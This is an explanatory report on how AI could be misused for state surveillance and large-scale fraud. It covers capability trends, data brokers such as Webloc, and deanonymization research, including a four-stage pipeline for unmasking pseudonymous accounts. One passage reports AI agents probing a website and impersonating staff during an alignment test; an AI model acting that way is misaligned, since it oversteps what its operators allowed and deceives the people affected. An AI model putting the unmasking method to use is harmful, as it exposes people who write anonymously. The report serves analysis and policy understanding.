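# Misuse of superintelligent AI for social control and large-scale financial fraud

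## What the threat is and how to test a claim about it

Governments, companies and criminals can use artificial intelligence to watch and subdue people, or to defraud them. Before computers, secret police kept card files on citizens, and swindlers wrote their letters by hand. The new possibility is that software could do the skilled part of this work cheaply and in enormous quantity. Researchers disagree about how much difference this would make.

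Superintelligent AI means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. No public system is known to fully meet that description, so most of the evidence concerns large language models and agents. Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that can read, write and reason in ordinary language. Agents are language models set up to take many steps by themselves, such as searching, messaging or running software.

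Social control is the use of surveillance, manipulation and enforcement to keep a population from opposing those in power. It differs from ordinary policing in its purpose, since the same camera network can be used to find a burglar or to list everyone who attended a demonstration. Large-scale financial fraud means taking money by deception, either from many victims or in very large sums from a few. It includes authorised payment scams, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. Breaking into a bank's computers to steal from it involves less deception but uses many of the same AI abilities, so it also belongs to the subject.

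### Misuse, and AI acting on aims of its own

Misuse is the intentional use of AI by a person or organisation to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates it from misalignment, where a system pursues goals that its makers did not want, and from systemic risks, which emerge from many uses of AI together without anyone intending the result. A misused AI may work exactly as designed. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the word more broadly, for any catastrophe that comes from human decisions about AI, including wars that escalate by mistake. The narrower meaning is more useful for choosing defences, because an adversary who intends harm will look for a way round them.

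Misuse can be legal, because a government can write laws that permit the surveillance it wants. An official who carries out that surveillance may not break any rules.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because a remedy for misaligned AI can make misuse easier. Much safety research tries to make systems reliably do what their operators ask, and that reliability would also help a government hunt its critics. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* imagines AI systems doing the work of tax officials, and points out that they would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if told to pursue the government's political opponents.

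Some incidents are hard to classify as misuse or misalignment. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff during an outside company's test of how well AI systems keep to their operators' intentions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents reached no private data. The episode resembles misuse if a person told the agents to do this, but it is misalignment if they came up with the idea themselves. The website's owner might see the same traffic in both cases, so some defences, such as limits on what an unknown visitor can do, work without knowing which it was.

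### What the strongest systems can do in December 2026

Four developments are relevant to surveillance and fraud: AI agents work for longer, they find ways into computer networks, their price is falling fast, and models that anyone can download remain close behind the leading models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human needs to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update, puts the horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. According to the full title of the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting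 harder to measure.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon also measures human working time on software tasks, not how long an agent could keep up a false identity in conversation, which matters more to a swindler.

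AI models perform worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November, a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A superintelligence, as defined above, would have to perform well on both kinds of task.

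AI models became much better at hacking, and did so abruptly, during 2026. In April an Anthropic model became the first to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December the two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It also lists conditions that helped the model: the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The test is therefore strong evidence of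 skill, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a guarded company.

The price of AI affects how many people can afford such skill, and how often they can use it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. At the average rate, AI work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two.

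The rate varies widely around that average. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year by the time it is two years old. Estimates also depend on the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. These figures cover only the price of answering benchmark questions. A reader commenting on the Epoch article argued that open-ended work also needs retries, checking and a person to sign it off, and expected the total cost to fall far more slowly. This is probably right for a bank, but it may be less true of a fraudster, who loses little by sending a clumsy message to a stranger.

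Cheap models also make it possible to run large numbers of agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, or roughly one for every four people alive. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot supervise or withdraw it. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind frontier models on several general measures. Those measures do not test breaking into networks, but if the same lag holds there, the skills frontier models have in December 2026 would reach home computers around the end of 2027. One graphics card can run only a few agents at once, however, so running thousands would still take money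 or stolen computing power.

### Five questions for any claim of misuse

Warnings about AI often go straight from a capability to a disaster. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) object to this in warnings about extinction. They break each scenario into steps and argue that every step needs its own evidence, since support for one does not carry over to the others. They also distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and the ability to coordinate. The same approach works for surveillance and fraud, where it involves asking five questions.

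1. Who acts, and with what access? A state can order a telephone company to hand over records that a criminal would have to buy or steal. Access to the AI matters too. A customer of a developer's online service leaves a trail that the developer can inspect, while someone running an open-weight model at home leaves none.
2. What are the steps? "AI-enabled fraud" is too vague to judge. Finding victims, winning their trust, getting them to pay and moving the money out of reach are separate jobs with separate obstacles.
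3. Which step limits scale today? The limiting step is the stage that holds down the size of the whole scheme, such as skilled labour, victims' attention or moving stolen money.
4. Does AI remove that limit, and at what cost? A system that speeds up some other step may save its operator effort without making the scheme any bigger.
5. Who could notice and stop it? Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and add that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. A bank that delays every unusual transfer by a day needs no theory of who sent the instruction.

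A hypothetical case shows why the limiting step matters. A gang can hold 50 conversations with victims a day, enough to bring in $40,000, but it controls only enough bank accounts to move $20,000 a day before the banks close them. If an AI held 5,000 conversations a day, the gang would still take in only $20,000. However, it could dismiss most of its staff and spend the savings on recruiting people to lend their accounts, so AI may still raise this limit indirectly over time.

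Limits differ in kind, and greater intelligence helps with some far more than with others.

| Kind of limit | Examples in social control | Examples in fraud | What a more capable AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | Reading and connecting millions of records | Writing convincing messages, finding flaws in software | Do the work itself |
| Physical | Cameras, data centres, police officers, prisons | Handling cash, computing hardware | Use what exists more efficiently; someone must still build or buy the rest |
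| Legal | Warrants, court review, data protection law | Identity checks, orders to freeze accounts | Look for loopholes or forge papers; it cannot grant real authority |
| Social | Officials who obey, neighbours who inform | Victims' trust and attention, willing accomplices | Persuade people, or do the jobs of those who refuse |

The social row is the hardest to judge. Rulers have always needed thousands of clerks and officers to go along with their orders. When software does the clerks' work, part of that social limit becomes an intellectual one. The discussion of lasting control covers how far this could go towards automated rule.

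*It's 2030 and we fucked up* draws a related distinction between informational and physical bottlenecks to explain why cyberattacks are common while chemical, biological and nuclear attacks are very rare. Someone planning a chemical, biological or nuclear attack must obtain materials, manufacture a weapon and distribute it without being caught. Online fraud, like cyberattacks, faces mostly informational bottlenecks. Social control faces more physical ones, since at some point it requires people to enforce it in person.

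### How fast capability turns into effects

Whether more intelligence would sweep the remaining limits aside is the main dispute behind every forecast in this field.

Those who expect it to do so start by observing that many limits are really shortages of skilled labour. Grey and Segerie hold that a single motivated person with AI help could potentially accomplish what once took teams of experts and large resources. In ordinary game theory, both players know all the available moves, but *It's 2030 and we fucked up* notes that a player with a large enough advantage in intelligence could predict the opponent's strategy and use moves that the opponent does not know exist. On this view, today's limiting steps are weak evidence about what superintelligent AI could do, because people who cannot see a way round an obstacle are poor judges of whether one exists. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply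 to the sceptics, adds that the sceptical position is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue the opposing case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how quickly it affects the world depends more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

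*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the three, describes a case that applies directly to surveillance. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked impressive in its developer's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software, the number of serious flaws made public jumped. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before that model. Here capability had a large effect within months. But finding a flaw is an intellectual step, and hospitals and city halls still have to install the repair. Many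 of them cannot afford a full-time security employee. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. However, three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals will miss most attacks on companies.

The argument that organisations adapt slowly also needs adjusting before it applies to misuse. The delays Kapoor and colleagues describe come largely from regulation, professional norms and institutional inertia. These would do little to slow a criminal gang, but they would slow a ministry that wants to watch a whole country, as well as the banks, courts and police forces that would have to respond to either. Slow adaptation could therefore restrain a government's surveillance programme for years while leaving fraud victims exposed.

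Both sides expect rapid progress on the intellectual steps, so it seems reasonable to extrapolate boldly on those and to demand separate evidence for the other steps. Nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so there are only arguments about whether one would find a way around physical, legal and social limits.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for a type of misuse may be an argument, a simulation, a test on people or an observed case. These grades describe how well established the misuse is, but any of them can mislead.

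An argument that depends on several steps can be weak even when each step sounds plausible. If a scheme needs five independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole scheme succeeds about a third of the time. Scoring an argument does not make it more reliable. Martin rates the plausibility of a stable worldwide totalitarian order as low, but acknowledges that such ratings rest on initial intuition and judgement. Researchers in the 2019 survey behind his report gave a median score of 2 out of 7 for confidence in their own estimates.

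A simulation shows what a system can do under conditions the tester chose, such as the absence of defenders in the AI Security Institute's test. Simulated fraud has a worse problem when a language model plays the victim. The model has no savings to lose and no relatives to question the transfer, and its training may have made it unusually agreeable. Simulations can also understate what a system can do if the tester sets it up badly or stops when a patient criminal might have carried on.

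Experiments on people use real participants instead of an imaginary victim, and usually pay them. Paid participants read a message to the end because that is their job, whereas most people who receive a scam message delete it. Participants also know that the researchers will not take their money. Researchers generally measure a stand-in for the harm, such as a click or a changed answer on a questionnaire, often within minutes. These conditions may exaggerate the effect of a single message, but they may also understate the effect of weeks of friendly contact, since few studies last that long.

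Documented cases prove that a misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how often. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public ledger, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. There were 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026. The compilers warn that these totals count only attacks that people noticed and reported. They consider AI use confirmed in 146 of the cases, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. AI carried out the attack on its own in 25 cases and assisted a human in 197.

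AI-enabled fraud is harder to count than AI-enabled hacking, because the victim is often the one who recognises the crime and cannot tell whether a fluent message came from a machine. As AI improves, this fraud becomes harder to recognise, so the count could fall even as the fraud spreads. The count could also rise only because investigators have started to look. Developers can use their records to confirm that their own models were involved, but nobody has such records for a model running on a private computer.

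### Five statistical terms

Studies of persuasion use different questionnaires, so researchers compare their results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average (it is the square root of the average squared distance from it). Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 20 points, and a message raises the average from 50 to 54. The effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who started at the average and moved up 4 points now rates the policy higher than about 58 per cent of the people who never saw the message.

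The other terms concern systems that search for something rare. Take a bank that handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent.

- The base rate is the share of cases that really have the trait being searched for: 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. If it catches 900 of the 1,000 frauds, its recall is 90 per cent. The sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases, had a recall of about one third.
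- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system wrongly flags. If it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments, the rate is 1 per cent.
- Precision is the share of the system's findings that are true. The bank now has 10,890 alerts, 900 of them correct, so precision is about 8 per cent.

A system that finds 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest payments sounds excellent, yet eleven of every twelve alerts are false. The formula shows why:

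precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the base rate is tiny, even a small error rate among the innocent can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose a government uses an equally accurate system to search a city of a million adults for ten people planning a revolt. It finds nine of them but also flags about 10,000 people who are planning nothing. For even half of its alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about nine in a million.

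## Judging surveillance: identifying and profiling people at scale

### From collecting records to reading them

Government surveillance was once limited by how much information people could collect in person. During the Vietnam war, the US Army infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's groups. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* puts that programme at some 1,500 agents and at least 100,000 files on Americans, or about 67 per agent.

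Phones and internet services now produce such records as a by-product. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes a National Security Agency programme that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Suppose people there made 500,000 calls a day, averaging three minutes each. Just listening to them all would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts. An agency can easily hold more data than it can examine or even keep track of. *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023) describes an official review which found that US intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting, what types, or what they were doing with it.

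Software has helped identify and profile people for decades, mostly by matching records. Programs like those made by the US company Palantir link databases that share a name, telephone number or other identifier. US immigration officers have used one of these programs to find previously unknown connections between people and organisations. But analysts had to sort information into categories before such tools could use it, which is hard to do with text like a rambling forum post.

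Language models can infer things from a post that the writer never stated. Someone who complains about a particular tram line, mentions marking exams and asks about nurseries has revealed roughly where they live, what they do and that they probably have a small child. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a team of four AI agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. Other research, cited by Just Security, found that models can infer political ideology from text that does not mention it.

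An analyst can therefore start from a trait and ask who has it. Just Security gives two examples: asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, and asking who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Language models search by meaning, so a question about protest organisers can turn up a person whose messages never contain the word "protest". Open questions also weaken a common safeguard, because some US rules apply when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, and an open question can identify the same person without either.

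### What brokers sell and who buys it

Commercially available data consists of records of people's movements, browsing and purchases that brokers sell to customers, including governments. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, is the fullest public account of one product built on this data. Webloc gives customers a constantly updated stream of records from up to 500 million mobile devices and lets them see records from up to three years ago.

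The records come from phones by two routes. Many apps contain components written by other companies, which can collect any data the app can access. The other route is advertising. When an app or website shows an advert, an automated auction chooses which one, sending the user's details to dozens or hundreds of potential bidders in under a second. This happens to the average European a few hundred times a day. Surveillance companies buy the details from brokers or join the auctions themselves.

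A typical record contains a device identifier, a time, a location, the app in use and technical details of the phone. Auction records may add age, gender, interests and purchases. The US Federal Trade Commission says that many businesses routinely link the identifiers, which the advertising industry has long called anonymous, to names, addresses and phone numbers. Even without such a link, a phone that is at one address overnight and another during working hours has few possible owners. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding that four points in time and place were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

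Much of this data is wrong, as the industry admits, and Apple's privacy settings have reduced the supply of precise locations. Citizen Lab argues that for targeted surveillance it does not matter if 90 per cent of the data is flawed, as long as the target's device is in the set. That is fair when an officer is following one known person and can discard readings that make no sense, but not when searching a whole population, because a wrong location can place somebody at a demonstration they never attended.

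The buyers include US federal agencies and local police. Citizen Lab lists Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the military and police departments from Los Angeles to small cities among Webloc's customers. According to press reports collected by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history. In March 2026 the FBI's director told senators that the bureau also buys location data. The Washington Times (2026) noted that this reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023.

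Outside the United States, El Salvador's national police bought Webloc in 2021, and Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used it since at least 2022. CyberInsider reports that Hungary renewed its licences in March 2026. The list of buyers is surely incomplete. Citizen Lab sent 96 freedom of information requests across Europe, and 39 British police forces would neither confirm nor deny that they held any information about Webloc.

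### Finding the person behind an account

Location records show where a phone went, but not what its owner thinks. People often say what they think under a pseudonym. A skilled investigator could often work out who they were, but until recently they were protected mainly by the hours this took. Lermen and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether language models remove that protection.

In one experiment, researchers gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn page (a public CV) in their profile. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, links and account handles from the summary. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for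 the other 87, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The researchers also tested the agent on people who really were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The researchers judged that the agent had identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, but nobody could confirm the answers.

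A web-searching agent is hard to study because much of the work happens inside a commercial search engine. For the other experiment, Lermen and colleagues therefore built a four-stage pipeline that matches profiles in one collection to profiles in another.

1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and writes a summary of whatever could identify them, such as job, city, interests and details let slip in passing.
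2. Search. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest, which is quick even among millions.
3. Reason. A language model compares the leading candidates (100 of them in the LinkedIn test) and picks one or none. A stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match. The operator sets a threshold and discards everything below it, which raises precision and lowers recall.

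In the main test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted a well-known method from the 2000s that had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Their version compares lists of fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to the rare ones. In another test, they split the activity of 9,781 film fans on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, between the main film forum and five smaller ones. They then tried to match each fan's two sets of activity using only the opinions of films in them.

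| Task and method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News, with careful reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit film forums, with careful reasoning | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Most of the gain at 99 per cent precision comes from the reasoning stage. Similarity search is good at getting the right person onto a shortlist but does poorly at picking that person out.

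The film result shows that people are easier to identify the more they reveal. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90 per cent precision, the pipeline matched 3.1 per cent of them, and 48.1 per cent of users who had mentioned ten or more films in both.

Both experiments have a bias that matters when applying their results to dissidents. To check their answers, the researchers needed people whose identities were already public. People who link an account to a CV are not hiding, and their posts still contain years of careless detail after the researchers remove the link. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the real world.

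That argument is weaker when the person is not in the database at all. In most of the tests every account had a true match somewhere in the collection, whereas the author of a hostile pamphlet may have no LinkedIn page. The researchers give a formula for this case:

precision = (π × T) ÷ (π × T + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, T is the share of those that the system matches correctly, and W the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match for which the system still names somebody. As matches become rarer, F comes to matter most. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9 per cent of those matches at 90 per cent precision.

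This estimate is uncertain. With those numbers, the formula gives 90 per cent only if F is about one in a million, but the researchers had just about 5,000 accounts without a match to measure F on. If F were really one in 5,000, precision would be about 4 per cent.

### Later tests with newer models

Several groups have since repeated the finding in other settings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents very little information about each person in the Netflix data. The agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical method. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models correctly guessed who had written anonymous scientific papers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for human researchers.

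*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 AI set-ups on 822 artificial interviews based on real people with a public presence. The best five each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the subjects, and two of those five used open-weight models. Masking names and places helped little. In a sample of interviews that had proved identifiable, at least one system still identified the subject in 85 per cent after masking. Genuine interviews were much harder to identify. Among all 1,250 that Anthropic had released, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4 per cent), although they used a smaller model for that part.

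In the most recent test, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single piece of writing, without web access or a list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31 per cent of the recent Reddit comments it was tested on. It also named the reviewer for 55 per cent of some 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. On a sample of those reviews, it was right about 76 per cent of the time when given the conference's public list of reviewers. Governments usually have such lists, whether of a ministry's staff or a university's students.

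The Reddit result names only an account, so a government would still need another step, such as the matching described above, to identify the person. Success also depends heavily on how much the person has written. Fable 5.2 recognised 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted in the forum more than 500 times in the past year, and 2 per cent of comments by people who had not posted there before. The models seem to recognise people whose writing was in their training data. The method is a real danger to a prominent blogger who starts an anonymous account, but almost none to a factory worker who has never posted anything.

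An operator who wants only reliable answers can use the models' own confidence as a guide. Just Security cites research in which five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 per cent, but Fable 5.2 underestimated its own. When it put its confidence at 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Similarly, Wen and Li found 89 to 97 per cent precision among the confident answers of their six best set-ups. Deanonymization therefore works well today against a minority of people, and the operator can usually tell which identifications are correct.

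### Searching a population for organisers

Finding the people who might lead unrest is a vaguer task than working out who wrote a text, which is a question with a definite answer. Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 protest organisers among 10 million people, a base rate of one in 10,000. It uses a system with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

In a population of 10 million that includes 1,000 organisers, the system flags 900 of the organisers and misses 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 people, or 99,990. Of the 100,890 people flagged, only 900 are organisers, a precision of about 0.9 per cent.

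With human investigators, the scheme would probably stop there, because an officer who spent one day on each name would need more than 400 years. But an AI agent could do a second check of the same quality. If its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would keep 810 of the 900 organisers and about 1,000 of the 99,990 others, which raises precision to about 45 per cent. At the $1 to $4 a profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, the second check would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000, which a state can easily afford.

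However, the price comes from Lermen and colleagues' study of identification, which did not test whether an agent can tell an organiser from a bystander. The 90 per cent and 1 per cent figures are assumptions.

The two checks are also very unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. The first check flags innocent people whose contacts and movements look like an organiser's, such as a trade union official, a journalist who covers protests or an organiser's sister. A second check that reads the same records will find the same resemblance. The table shows what happens when the second check still keeps 810 organisers but repeats more of the first one's mistakes.

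| Share of the 99,990 false flags that the second check confirms | Innocent people left on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 9,999 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 49,995 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 99,990 | 0.8% |

Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a model's mistakes can be strongly linked across runs. They ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, and it got about 69 per cent of them wrong in each run. If the mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 16 per cent of the comments wrong in all five runs, but it got 63 per cent wrong every time. Most of those comments presumably contained too little information for another run to help.

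Repeating the question has some value because wrong answers tend to vary. Fable 5.2 gave the same answer all five times for about a third of the comments, and roughly three quarters of those answers were right. But repetition can't expose the error when a model names the same wrong person all five times. Using a different company's model may also help less than it seems to. Desai and colleagues found that one model's familiarity with a writer predicts another model's accuracy, so different models tend to lack information about the same people.

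A second check can also dismiss evidence that should have cleared someone. When Wen and Li replaced details in their interviews with plausible false ones, several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors and kept the name they had already chosen.

An independent check would need different evidence, such as reports from an informant or a team watching a meeting. Gathering that evidence would take people, and the software was supposed to remove the need for them.

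The government might also never be able to measure the assumed rates of 90 per cent and 1 per cent. As Just Security points out, if a system flags someone as a threat and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the system was wrong or something else prevented the threat. The same is true of a suspected organiser who never organises anything. A bank can correct its system because it eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, but a secret police force that arrests everyone on its list never learns which of them would not have acted.

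### Why a ruler may accept false alarms

All this counts against the system only if its owner minds punishing the wrong people, as a court must. A ruler who mainly wants to prevent unrest may be satisfied with a list of 100,890 people, 1 per cent of the population, that includes 90 per cent of the organisers. If everyone on it loses a passport or a government job, most of the organisers are punished and the mistakes do the ruler little harm.

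Mistakes in profiling may even help an authoritarian government, because people who cannot tell what will get them flagged may avoid anything that could, including legal meetings. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) lists anticipatory repression, meaning intimidation and harassment before any opposition has formed, as a characteristic of authoritarian rule.

Lower-level officials have their own reasons to accept a doubtful flag. Just Security notes that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a warning that proves right than for acting on one that proves wrong. People also tend to trust machine output that is stated with confidence. Both tendencies exist in democracies, where the result could be a refused visa or a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

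But false alarms still create problems for a government that acts on them. Imprisoning 100,000 people costs far more than sending them warning messages. Threats also work only if obedience brings safety, and people who see loyal neighbours punished at random have less reason to obey. Sania and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that excluding whole groups can provoke mass opposition. Poor precision therefore protects people fairly well against expensive penalties such as prison, but hardly at all against cheap ones such as warnings.

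### Systems already in use

Governments already run very large surveillance systems, but the best-documented ones rely on cameras, databases and purchased records, not language models.

| System | Where | What it does | Main technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Combines records about residents of Xinjiang and flags people to the police | Linked databases |
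| Sfera | Russia | Recognises passengers on the Moscow metro | Face recognition |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Compare passers-by with a watchlist | Face recognition |
| Flock | United States | Reads and stores number plates | Image recognition |
| Webloc | United States, Hungary, El Salvador | Tracks phones | Purchased location data |
| Tangles | United States, El Salvador | Gathers a person's accounts, posts and contacts | Web searches, network analysis, face recognition |

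The Chinese platform shows what a state can do without a language model. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that the authorities treated habits such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door as grounds for suspicion. Rules this crude must produce enormous numbers of false alarms. The authorities used the platform anyway, which supports the view that a ruler can tolerate poor precision.

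The US Department of Homeland Security used Tangles to compile dossiers on protesters, according to an internal department report that Citizen Lab cites. The commentary *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) warns that Flock's number plate readers can track dissenters too. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Flock and the Chinese platform, and found similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies. The weaknesses included administrative records being repurposed for policing and staff ignoring rules meant to keep a human in charge. They also found that a system spread across many local agencies can escape oversight because nobody is responsible for the whole system.

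There is less evidence that governments use language models in this way. The clearest American example is a programme that press reports in early 2025 called "Catch and Revoke". Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* describes it as a reported AI-driven review of student visa holders' social media accounts. ARI, a US policy group, says the Department of Homeland Security has bought tools from Palantir and Babel Street that combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce automated threat assessments. Neither account establishes how much of the work a language model does or how often it is wrong.

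Intelligence agencies disclose somewhat more about their tools than about their targets. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote that they were using AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information "in a sea of data". The first two are typical uses of a language model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute over its ban on mass domestic surveillance. EPIC, a US privacy group, cites a New York Times report that the government had wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. This evidence shows that the military has the models and the data, and apparently an interest in combining them, but not that anyone has used the combination against political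 opponents.

### What more capable AI would change

A fall in price is the easiest change to foresee. Running a $1 to $4 investigation on all 10 million people in the organiser example would cost $10 million to $40 million today. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the average Roodman and Bye found for benchmark questions, the same investigations would cost about $0.8 million to $3 million. Governments could then investigate everyone before looking for reasons to suspect them.

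More capable systems will also be better at identifying people from little information. Fable 5.2 recognised nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. When Desai and colleagues let Fable 5.2 reason for as long as it could, its accuracy rose from 8 to 44 per cent on accounts it had only slight knowledge of, and from zero to about 8 per cent on accounts it had no knowledge of. Extra reasoning helped most when the model had a little information to work with, and it seems reasonable to expect the same of still better models.

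Even a superintelligent system cannot recover information that is missing from the records. Someone who will decide next month to organise a strike has left no trace of that decision, and people who expect to be watched can leave their phones at home. The system might be better than today's models at predicting what such people will do, but its owner would find it just as hard to check whether the predictions were right.

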